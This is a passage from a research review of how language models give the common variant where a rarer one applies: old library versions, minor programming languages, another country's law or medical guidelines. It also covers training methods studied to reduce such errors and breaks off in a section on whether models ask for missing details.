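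Of the tasks for which a model specified library versions, 37% to 56% included at least one release with a known vulnerability. In most cases, the vulnerability had been public before the model's training data ended. When Wang and colleagues asked for the version in a comment beside each library, the chosen versions were compatible with the code in only 20% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The main problem was that the libraries didn't install. Compatibility was much worse on recent versions of Python than on somewhat older ones, which suggests that the models were writing for Python versions from a few years ago.

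### Rare programming languages

If a lopsided frequency ratio were enough to cause failure, models would be hopeless at any language much less popular than Python. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, compared nine languages, and these were among their counts of public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code:

| Language | Projects, July 2025 | Python projects for each one |
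|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 1 |
| R | 981,000 | 22 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 42 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 970 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 7,400 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 54,000 |

Four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, attempted 227 hard programming tasks, each translated into nine languages. The models scored 59% to 89% on Python and Java, 27% to 84% on R, Lua, Racket, Julia and Haskell, and 0% to 1% on Gleam and MoonBit.

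The 84% is surprising because Python has 22 times as many projects as even R, the most common of the five middle languages. Yet at least one model did about as well in one of these languages as models do in Python. This is probably because each prompt contained the first line of the function in the required language, and almost no Python program contains a line of Lua or Racket. The arithmetic of odds predicts that a cue this strong can outweigh a very large difference in how common the languages are.

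The near-zero scores on Gleam and MoonBit suggest that the models knew too little about these languages. Gleam's first stable version came out in March 2024 and MoonBit's compiler in December 2024, and before March 2024 GitHub had only 560 Gleam projects and 7 MoonBit ones. Additional training on the little code available raised scores to about 15%, which also suggests that the models lacked knowledge rather than the ability to use it. Both languages have a lot in common with mainstream ones, but that wasn't enough for the models to write working programs on hard tasks.

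It may even have shaped the mistakes. A Python list corresponds to an `Array` in MoonBit, while the nearest match for a Python array is a `FixedArray`. A model that has hardly seen MoonBit could easily use `Array` in its Python sense. This error would be a substitution that also reflects a knowledge gap, and a stronger cue would not prevent it.

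## How often do models apply the wrong country's law or medical rules?

When a question names no country, models often describe the rules of whichever country dominates text in the question's language. No error message flags the mistake, as it would if a query were written for the wrong database. Naming the country helps, and the strongest models then do very well on multiple-choice questions about law. They still often go wrong when the only cue is a date in the facts of a case, and somewhat older models often went wrong when a doctor named a guideline from outside the United States. Nobody appears to have measured substitution for several pairs of countries where it seems most likely.

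### Questions that name no country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as taxes, labor rights and unemployment insurance, without naming a country, agency or statute. They gave each prompt in English and Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They ran each prompt with no system prompt, with one asking for a helpful and concise answer, and with one asking for a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written them, and recorded whose rules each one described. A second annotator agreed with the first on 83% of a sample of 150 answers.

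Averaged over the seven models, the answers divided as follows, in percent:

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| "Helpful" | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| "Helpful" | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| Single answer | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
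| Single answer | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

When told to give one answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their Chinese answers. This instruction tripled the American share in English but hardly changed the Chinese share in Chinese, because models answering in Chinese already tended to assume China. Under all three conditions, all seven models favored American rules in English and Chinese rules in Chinese, regardless of which country the model came from.

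The questions in this audit didn't come from users in a particular country, so no answer was wrong in itself. An answer becomes a default error when it gives one country's rules to someone who lives in another. If 40% of the people asking in English lived outside the United States and models had to give a single answer, about 30% of everyone asking in English would get American rules that didn't apply to them.

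The dominant neighbor therefore changes with the language of the question. It is American law for someone in Dublin who asks in English and Chinese law for someone in Toronto who asks in Chinese, even though the model may know the rules they need. The simplest explanation is that the frequency ratio differs between languages, because English text on income tax is mostly about the United States and Chinese text on it is mostly about China. Wang and Suresh suggest this too, but their test can't separate it from the effects of human feedback or hidden instructions from providers. Their prompts were also bare phrases, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", while real questions often contain more clues.

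A familiar complaint is that models give Canadians American tax rules, but the evidence seems to be only anecdotal. Wang and Suresh cite a report by CanadianSME, a small-business publication, that accountants were correcting such advice during the 2026 tax season. Such reports show that the error happens, but not how often, or whether the clients had told the model where they lived.

### Questions that name the place

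Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, named a city in every prompt. They took 100 requests for legal advice from the online forum Reddit, removed anything that pointed to a particular country, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarize it. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept the most common response, which gave them 900 answers. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the provisions themselves:

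| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major error | 24% | 37% | 46% |

The minor errors include small slips, such as citing the subsection next to the right one.

These rates measure accuracy, not how often models substitute one jurisdiction's law for another's. The models almost never cited a law that didn't exist, and the laws they cited most often for Sydney were Australian, so they used the place to choose a statute. Most mistakes were in describing what the statute said or citing the right part of it. Curran and colleagues didn't check whether the wrong summaries would have been correct in another jurisdiction.

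All 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, got it wrong, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act. Several other Australian states have their own Residential Tenancies Act, so the wrong summaries are worth checking against those. A match would mean the models were substituting one state's law for another's. Otherwise, they probably didn't know the provisions.

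Newer models do much better when they only have to recognize the right rule. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about what followed from the same facts under the law of China, California or Germany. If a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the minor may be able to cancel the contract in California, while in Germany the contract may need a parent's consent. The wrong options included rules from the other two places. When told the jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose correctly 99.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 98.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%. Small models did worse, especially on German law. Qwen3-8B scored 95% on Chinese law, 90% on Californian and 57% on German.

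The top scores are probably inflated, because a question entered the benchmark only if three other models agreed on the answer, which would have removed many hard questions. In a different task, the models had to match all three jurisdictions with their conclusions. Claude succeeded 87% of the time, GPT-5.6 44% and Gemini 41%. Yang and colleagues interpret the low scores as a failure to keep legal systems apart, but I doubt the scores show that.

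Each country's scores suggest that when GPT-5.6 failed, it usually got all three countries wrong, whereas a model that swapped two countries would get the third right. A problem with the answer format might explain why GPT-5.6 failed this way on questions that earlier GPT and Gemini models had helped to select by agreeing on the answers.

China, California and Germany are also fairly easy to tell apart. Substitution is more likely where a small jurisdiction has a large, closely related neighbor, as with Scotland and England, Austria and Germany, or Quebec and the rest of Canada. No published test seems to measure how often it happens between any of these pairs.

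Models don't always substitute a better-known law for one they often get wrong. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data-protection law covers a given subject. They answered 94% to 100% of these questions correctly for the GDPR, the European Union's law, but only 7% to 40% for Saudi Arabia's. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference. In some questions, Alrajeh asked for the Saudi article on a right that exists only in the GDPR, such as the right to move one's data to another service. In 15 answers where the GDPR's article number was the obvious one to substitute, no model gave it. When the models missed a Saudi article that did exist, 40% of their wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. This pattern suggests a gap in the models' knowledge of Saudi law rather than substitution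 of the GDPR.

### When a new code replaces an old one

When a country replaces a law, the old and new versions become variants of each other. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property and other subjects. The old statutes generally still govern earlier events, so a court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply them.

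Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old law and half under the new code. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. Every model scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors cited the new code where the old law applied, and at most 14% cited the old law where the new code applied.

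The models had learned a good deal about both versions. When shown the text of a provision that had changed substantially, they identified which version it came from 88% to 100% of the time. A reminder to consider when the events took place, with no rule for choosing between versions, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to about 11%. Most of these errors therefore look like substitutions in which the model gave too little weight to the dates in the facts, which are an indirect cue. Users would encounter the error less often than the test implies, because most new disputes concern recent events.

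Models can also favor the older law. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, LawShift, in which models fell back on outdated concepts after changes to Chinese criminal law. Age alone evidently doesn't determine which version models favor. The Civil Code had been in force for several years before the models in the newer test came out, so text about it had time to accumulate. Post-training may also reward answers that use current law. Both explanations are guesses without counts from the training data.

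A new code can also reuse the old article numbers for different rules. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) compared Vietnam's labor codes of 2012 and 2019. Of 178 article numbers that appear in both, 155 (87%) now have mostly different wording. Annual leave moved from Article 111 to Article 113, and Article 111 now covers weekly breaks. The study measured legal texts and published answers, not models. But a model that learned the old number would send a worker asking about annual leave to the article on weekly breaks, and the worker might not notice the mistake because that article is also about time off.

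India's new criminal codes, which took effect in July 2024, should provide an even larger experiment. Murder, for example, moved from section 302 of the 1860 Penal Code to section 103 of its replacement. The old code still governs earlier offenses, and researchers still use it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) lists provisions from it. *Lightweight Domain Adaptation of a Large Language Model for Legal Assistance* (2025) describes an assistant built on a collection that includes the new codes, but its main result is a bar-exam score, which doesn't measure how often a model cites the old code by mistake. There seems to be no published measurement of that.

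### Medical guidelines

Medicine has the clearest evidence of both default and override errors. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline on brain or spine imaging conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. They asked three models which scan to order, at first without naming a guideline and then with an instruction to follow a named one. Two neuroradiology specialists, one still in training, judged the answers. The counts below are out of 30:

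| | o3 (US) | Mistral Large (France) | DeepSeek R1 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, English: followed the American one | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No guideline named, French: followed the American one | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| American guideline named: followed it | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Other guideline named: followed it | 11 | 9 | 9 |

Asking in French made little difference, whereas asking in Chinese changed the assumed country in Wang and Suresh's audit. One reason may be that French pointed to the non-American guideline in only some cases, while in others that guideline came from Britain or elsewhere. American research may also dominate the medical literature that models learn from in any language. The French and Chinese models also leaned toward American guidelines, so having a non-American developer doesn't remove the bias.

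When the prompt named a non-American guideline, the models failed to follow it in 63% to 70% of cases. That is an upper limit on how often they substituted the American guideline, because some wrong answers may have matched neither one. Some failures probably happened because the models didn't know the guideline, since they followed 24 to 27 of the 30 non-American guidelines when given the full text. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

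A newer study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap in Google's Gemini models. It used 731 patient scenarios built around differences between the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. The models did worse when judged against the international edition, and web search narrowed the gap without closing it.

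Much of medicine is the same across countries, which limits the harm. *GP or ChatGPT?* compared models with general practitioners in several countries. Both chose antibiotics about equally well wherever the patient was, because countries use much the same drugs, but the doctors were better at applying their national guidelines. In Kenya, however, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* found that models outscored local clinicians on agreement with medical guidelines, averaging 4.25 to 4.72 against 2.86. OpenAI's o3 also scored higher on attention to regional conditions. A model can therefore be useful in a country that is rare in its training data, although average ratings could hide occasional uses of another country's rules.

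An emergency number is either right or wrong for the user's country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which researchers sent chatbots increasingly alarming messages, ending with one written as if by a person about to take a bottle of pills. Without the user's location, most of the chatbots that offered a number offered an American one. These are default errors, and a person in crisis may not notice or correct them.

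Drug names and units also differ between countries. Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen, and someone who doesn't know they are the same drug could take both and exceed the safe dose. American laboratories usually report blood glucose in milligrams per deciliter, while British ones use millimoles per liter, which gives a number about 18 times smaller. No one seems to have published measurements of how often models use the wrong country's names or units.

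### Why users and second models miss the error

Looking up a citation exposes an invented law but not a real law from the wrong place. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, a court sanctioned lawyers who had filed precedents that ChatGPT had made up. A search for those precedents would have found nothing. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, point out that a statement imported from another legal system "may be true somewhere else". Their example comes from a single rule. A person who loses an ordinary federal civil case in the United States has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if a federal agency is a party. If a model told someone who had sued an agency that the limit was 30 days, it would be citing a real rule on the right subject, but the person might give up an appeal that was still open.

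Court records contain little direct evidence of substitution, but one case shows how an omission can pass unnoticed. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom discussed using ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) recounts that he asked about "toboggan", which means a sled but in some regions also a knitted cap, and ChatGPT mentioned only the sled. Newsom could spot the omission because he had a dictionary that gave the regional meaning.

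Most people who ask for legal advice have nothing to compare it with, and they may trust a model's advice more than a lawyer's. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) found that lay people could tell the two apart but still favored the model's. The model's stated confidence won't help them spot fabricated citations either, since 91% of those in the test of Saudi and European law came with a confidence of at least 0.8.

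Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help detect when it doesn't know the answer, but is less useful for detecting when it substitutes another country's rules. Curran and colleagues found far fewer errors in the answers that a model repeated most consistently over ten attempts. But a model that strongly favors the dominant country's rules will also repeat itself, so a consistent answer may still apply the wrong country's rules.

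A second model is a poor check on the first when it favors the same country's rules. In the imaging cases with no guideline named, each model followed the American guideline in 27 of 30. Any two of them therefore agreed on it in at least 24 cases, and a French doctor who consulted both would have taken their agreement as confirmation. On one inheritance question from a Taiwanese exam, Chen and colleagues found that all 13 models were wrong and that 11 chose the same wrong answer, so a vote among them would also have been wrong. In the question, a widower had given one son money to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a shop. The correct answer gave the first son a larger share of the estate, but the 11 models divided it equally. They may have applied another country's rule or ignored the gifts.

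Like translated test questions, translated grading criteria can carry over another country's rules. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted a medical benchmark for Japan and found that language models could reliably replace routine names, but that changing the structure and weighting of the criteria required specialists. A grader using only the translation could mark down an answer that was right for a patient in Japan.

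## Which training practices help a model keep rare variants apart?

Training that shows a model the right and wrong forms in the same context has produced the largest measured drops in substitution. Those results concern outdated function calls, which hardly anyone still wants. There is less evidence for variants that both remain in use, such as GNU sed and the Mac's sed. More data and source labels can help, but few studies checked whether a model trained on the rare variant starts giving it to people who need the common one.

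### Changing the mixture

The simplest remedy is to show the model the rare variant more often. Developers of multilingual models commonly do this with *temperature sampling*. If source i contains n_i passages, the training program draws from it with probability p_i, where:

p_i ∝ n_i^α

An α of 1 keeps the original proportions, and a smaller α brings them closer together. Suppose 98% of the passages about sed use the GNU form and 2% use the Mac form. At α = 0.5, the program takes the square roots of these percentages, 9.90 and 1.41, and rescales them to sum to 100%, which gives shares of 87.5% and 12.5%. The last column below shows how often a perfect predictor would still give a Mac user the GNU form if a cue in the prompt favored the Mac form by 20:1.

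| α | GNU share | Mac share | Frequency ratio | GNU form despite the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 49:1 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7:1 | 26% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1:1 | 5% |

At α = 0.5, each Mac passage appears in training about six times as often as before, and each GNU passage about 11% less often. The reduction for GNU is modest, but without a cue the model now produces the Mac form 12.5% of the time instead of 2%, which is too often if 98% of users are on Linux. The method also requires developers to know which variant each passage belongs to.

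Repeating facts in training doesn't always make a model learn them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training hardly helped; at 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

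Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for capacity, much like the ranking of features by utility described earlier. The threshold therefore depends on how often each fact appears, and even at 30% a single biography is only about a millionth of the text. The threshold also falls as models grow. In their experiments, doubling model size reduced the frequency needed by a factor of about 2.2. A developer who tests a data mixture on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that the rare data are useless.

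This reasoning suggests that discarding some of the rare data can help. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies when it trained on all of them. When it trained on a random half, accuracy rose to 37.5%. Accuracy was nearly zero again when it trained on 62.5% of them, because each biography appeared too rarely.

A less wasteful option is to restate the facts briefly. Gu and colleagues took real Wikipedia biographies and added one-line summaries with a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text fixed. Adding summaries equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts the model learned, and adding 30% increased it twentyfold. The equivalent for the Mac's sed might be a short list of its differences from GNU sed, since most commands are the same.

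Simply raising the share of rare data worked less well. At 30%, the 410-million-parameter model lost about two percentage points on general tasks and still recalled almost none of the biographies. None of these experiments measured substitution, though. The biographies had no common competitor, so the results show when a model learns rare facts, but not whether it uses them when a more common alternative exists.

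### Labeling the training text

Much of the text about sed never mentions an operating system, but a label can supply that cue. In the earlier example, with 100 Mac passages and 5,000 GNU ones, a mention of a Mac was too weak a cue to make the Mac form the better guess. If every passage started with a correct label, "macOS" would never appear above a GNU command, so the label would be a decisive cue.

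However, the labels have to be very accurate. If 1% are wrong, the macOS label appears on 99 Mac passages and 50 GNU ones, so a third of the passages with that label use the GNU form. If 0.1% are wrong, the share falls to about 5%.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether such labels help a model change its answer from one country to another. They trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, either as plain text or with each article's web address, country and continent at the top. They then asked 1,700 questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" for two countries with different answers. A model succeeded if its preference between the two answers moved the right way for both countries. These were the success rates when the test prompts included the labels:

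| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Mukherjee and colleagues found that training with labels added 1.7 and 2.8 points. Tripling the model's size helped far more, but even the best model failed on three-quarters of the pairs. They trained only one model per setting, so the small gains from labels might change in another run.

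In separate tests of how well the models predicted news text, the web address alone gave most of the benefit. It often shows both the country and the publication, so country and continent labels added little. When the researchers left one continent's news out of training, the models predicted that news worse, with or without labels. Similarly, a model can't learn a rule from a macOS label if the rule appears nowhere in the training text.

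Web addresses can also make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched the average score of a model trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. Developers who collect text from the web already have the addresses, so keeping them takes little extra work.

However, a model may come to depend on the label. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues trained models on sequences from 32 artificial grammars, with or without labels identifying the grammar. Given the first five tokens of an unlabeled sequence, models trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while models trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the scores were 82% and 83%, respectively.

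People usually ask for a sed command in a short, unlabeled prompt. Training with labels could therefore reduce override errors where the software supplies the label, but make the model worse at using a hint such as "my MacBook". *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a possible remedy, adding web addresses to the text for the first 90% of training and using plain text for the last 10%. It's unclear whether this would be enough for short prompts, because Higuchi and colleagues' label-trained models still failed after seeing plain sequences half the time.

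### Training on contrasting pairs

Contrastive training pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt. This shows the model directly which forms differ, so it doesn't have to infer that from labels.

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, applied this to deprecated function calls with a method called CURE. Each training example has the beginning of a program, one continuation with the old call and one with its replacement. The contrastive part of the loss is:

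loss = −log σ(average log P(new tokens) − average log P(old tokens))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and each average covers the tokens of one continuation. If the new continuation averages −1.5 and the old one −0.5, the difference is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two values, the loss falls to 0.31. CURE combines this loss with *unlearning*, which trains a model to stop producing specific output, here the old call.

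The results for one model, StarCoder2-3B, show why the contrast matters. On the programs used in training, its answers contained, in percent:

| Training | Old call | Replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 7.2 | 35.4 |
| Unlearning only | 11.7 | 18.6 | 69.7 |
| Unlearning and contrast | 4.2 | 51.6 | 44.2 |

Unlearning alone stopped most of the old calls, but the model usually wrote something other than the replacement. Adding the contrast nearly tripled the model's use of the replacement. On unseen code that already used current calls, the original models made the old call only 5% to 11% of the time, so there was less to correct. CURE still increased the use of replacements more than unlearning alone did. The version in the table lowered scores on HumanEval, a test of general programming, by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points across the four models.

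An answer in the "neither" column isn't necessarily wrong. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, point out that a program can often continue in several sensible ways. For example, code that checks whether an object is close to its target might measure the distance or compare the coordinates one by one. They compared eight unlearning methods on three models, using only prompts for which the original model had produced the old call in at least one of five attempts. They also tested *model editing*, which changes selected weights to replace one specific piece of knowledge. Some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, in percent, were:

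| Method | Old call | Replacement | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Gradient Difference | 5.4 | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Random labels | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Model editing | 0.8 | 88.0 | 4.3 |

The random-label method trains the model to answer these prompts with unrelated text. It almost eliminated the old calls and would rank first on that measure alone, but it left the model hardly able to program.

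Gradient Difference gave the best balance. It raises the loss on answers with the old call and lowers the loss on other answers that the original model gave to the same prompts. Lowering the loss on those other answers protects useful behavior, including use of the replacement when the model already knew it. In the other two models, use of the replacement rose much less, from 13.6% to 15.0% and from 16.2% to 19.6%.

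All the methods worked less well on calls that library developers had deprecated after the model's training data ended, probably because the training data contained those calls only as correct code, with little or no sign of a replacement.

### Why editing can damage other knowledge

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdaLoRA-L, the editing method in the table. It changes only the layers it identifies as important to one particular call but not to calls in general. In the paper's tests on three models, the edited models produced the name of the replacement call for at least 98% of the prompts used for editing, and for 74% to 84% of prompts with different code where the unedited model had used the same old call.

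Some of the damage still appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder, where the share of unrelated calls that matched the original model's output fell from 99% to 88%. HumanEval scores hardly changed, whereas Liu and colleagues found an average drop of about 90%.

The difference in results is most likely due to scale. Lin and colleagues report the time and memory needed for each edit and seem to have tested edits individually, while Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to large-scale editing. The two studies share several authors, so a mistake in reproducing the method is less likely. One edit may be harmless even though thousands in the same model cause damage. Editing would then be suitable for correcting one known mistake, but not for teaching a whole legal system or dialect.

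### Pairs that work in both directions

Unlearning a deprecated call is fairly safe because hardly anyone still needs it, but the GNU form of a sed command is correct for everyone on Linux. If training rewards only the Mac form, the model can lower its loss by making that form more likely for every user, including those on Linux.

Training on pairs in both directions would keep the model from learning a general preference for one form. For example, the Mac command would be rewarded when the prompt says "on macOS", and the GNU command when an otherwise identical prompt says "on Linux". A general shift toward either form would help on half the prompts and hurt on the other half, so the model would have to use the cue to do well on both. None of the three studies of deprecated calls trained on such pairs, because one of the two answers was always outdated.

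### Generating the missing data

Many rare variants have too few examples to build such pairs, so developers use a language model to generate more. This works best where a computer can check the results.

In *ExeSQL*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took questions with known SQLite queries and had GPT-4o translate the queries for PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle. They ran each translation on the target database and gave GPT-4o any error message so it could try again. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the successful translations and had it write its own queries. They added the queries that ran to the training examples and used the ones that failed as the wrong answers in preference training.

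The resulting model averaged 66.7% accuracy on the three databases, compared with 32.8% for the model it started from and 55.7% for GPT-4o. Removing the repeated rounds of writing and checking hurt most, lowering accuracy on MySQL from 72.9% to 60.1%, while removing preference training lowered it only to 70.3%.

The check tests only whether a query runs, so it keeps substitutions that run but return the wrong answer. For example, `5/2` gives 2 in SQLite but 2.5 in MySQL, so a query copied unchanged from one to the other can return a wrong result without raising an error. Comparing each result with that of the original SQLite query would catch many of these substitutions.

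Developers can also train on real data from a close relative of the rare variant. In *Beyond Language Boundaries*, Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025) grouped 19 programming languages by similarity and found that training on Java improved a model's summaries of Swift code by 19.8% on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with reference summaries. The summaries were in English, so this test didn't measure whether the model would write Java where it needed Swift.

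A sentence of Sa'idi Arabic can't be checked for correctness by running it, as code can. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, argues that models asked to write dialect text tend to replace its distinctive forms with those of the prestige variety. If later models train on that text, the loss can accumulate. For example, if each generation of models replaces 10% of the remaining dialect forms and the next trains only on the result, 59% of the original forms are left after five generations. Zaghouani offers an argument and guidelines, not measurements, but models do make this error. In the Portuguese tests described earlier, Qwen3-8B wrote mostly Brazilian forms when asked for European Portuguese.

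Adding such text is worse than adding nothing. If a developer labels Qwen3-8B's output "European Portuguese" and trains on it, the next model learns that the label often goes with Brazilian forms, so the label becomes a less reliable cue for European ones. Zaghouani recommends keeping human writing as the main source, labeling generated text, having native speakers review it, and tracking how often the dialect's characteristic forms appear. He suggests large projects might cap generated text at 20%.

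### Fine-tuning on the rare variant

When enough real text exists, developers can train an existing model further on the rare variant alone. Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, did this for Pharo, a programming language with about 2,000 public projects on GitHub, compared with some 26 million for Python. They first trained models on about 387,000 short pieces of Pharo code, mostly by having them fill gaps that covered a complete unit of syntax. Next they used gaps that began at arbitrary points, as they do when a programmer pauses while typing. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B filled these percentages of the gaps correctly:

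| Stage | Complete units | Arbitrary starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1 | 45.2 |
| After the first stage | 89.1 | 27.7 |
| After the second stage | 89.0 | 52.8 |

The first stage taught the model more Pharo but made it worse at the more realistic task, so the form of the training examples mattered as well as their number. After both stages, the small model did about as well on the realistic task as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 51.5%.

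Before training, about two-thirds of the failures across the five models tested were syntax errors, and training reduced these by a third. Some of these errors may have been carried over from Python or Java, but the error categories don't separate those from other mistakes.

Training on one variant can also make a model forget others, through the catastrophic interference described earlier. When Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 20% biographies, its loss on ordinary text rose so much that they stopped after 20 billion of the planned 32 billion tokens. The usual precaution is *rehearsal*, which mixes some of the earlier material into the new training. Kier and colleagues used it to preserve what the model had learned in the first stage, but they would have had to include Python in the mix to protect that as well.

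A model can also retain the common variant and still stop using it. AMALIA-9B, the model specialized in European Portuguese, is the best example, because it kept using many European forms even when users asked for Brazilian Portuguese.

A simple calculation shows how costly this can be. Suppose a model's odds in favor of the GNU command are 2.5:1 when the user mentions a Mac and 100:1 when the user mentions Linux. Fine-tuning on Mac commands then makes the Mac form 50 times more likely relative to the GNU form, whatever the prompt says:

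| | Wrong for Mac users | Wrong for Linux users | Wrong overall, if 95% use Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 71% | 1% | 4.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 5% | 33% | 32% |

The substitution rate for Mac users falls from 71% to 5%, so the result would look like a great success in a test that included only Mac prompts. Mixing in Linux examples that name the operating system would help prevent the shift, for the same reason that pairs in both directions would.

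### Did the studies measure substitution?

Most studies of these methods would miss such a shift:

| Practice | Study | Counted the common form given in place of the rare one? | Counted the reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent or more compact rare data | Gu and colleagues | No, only facts recalled | No |
| Source labels | Mukherjee and colleagues | Yes, but combined with the reverse | Yes, but combined |
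| Contrasting pairs | Tran and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Unlearning | Liu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Model editing | Lin and colleagues | Partly, through the share of old calls corrected | No |
| Generated queries | Zhang and colleagues, *ExeSQL* | No, only accuracy | No |
| Fine-tuning on a rare language | Kier and colleagues | No, only accuracy and broad error types | No |

The reverse error matters even for deprecated calls. It would mean using a new function in a project that still depends on an old version of the library, and many companies have such projects.

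The test of source labels is the only one in the table that a model can't pass by always favoring the rare variant, because its preference has to shift in the right direction for both countries. The gains in this test were also the smallest. The much larger gains from contrastive training and unlearning might shrink under the same test, or they might persist if some training pairs favored the rare variant and others the common one.

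## What can be done when the model answers?

Developers can reduce substitution without retraining a model, but the remedy has to match the error. Checking the finished answer can catch default errors, override errors and knowledge gaps, as long as the check uses the right variant.

### Finding out which variant applies

A coding tool can often avoid a default error by detecting the variant without asking the user. For example, it can run `sed --version`, which prints a version number with GNU sed and fails with the Mac's own version. Checking the operating system isn't enough, because some Mac users install GNU sed.

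Law offers no such test, and as Wang and Suresh point out, a model has to infer the jurisdiction before it can reason about the rules. The user's location is only a hint, because someone in Toronto may be asking about a flat in Florida. The system can ask, or it can answer and state its assumption. Asking is worthwhile if:

share of users who need another variant × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the question

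Suppose 5% of the people who ask about sed use the Mac version, a wrong command wastes two minutes of their time, and asking which version they use takes everyone ten seconds. Guessing then wastes an average of six seconds per person, so the tool should give the GNU command and add a line with the Mac form. If a wrong answer could make one tenant in 20 miss a deadline and lose their home, asking first is clearly worth the ten seconds.

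A stated assumption helps only users who read it and know which variant they need. *Thomson* (2026) includes a test of whether models notice missing facts in legal questions. In one item, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the prompt omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies. A model gets credit for naming a missing fact, asking about it or making its answer depend on it.

### Do models ask when they should?

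Models often fail to ask even when they can't do the task without more information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and software tasks and removed or obscured three to five essential details in each. Agents could recover a detail by asking a specific question about it. The results on the database tasks, in percent, were:

| Model | Tasks passed with full information | Tasks passed when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
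|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
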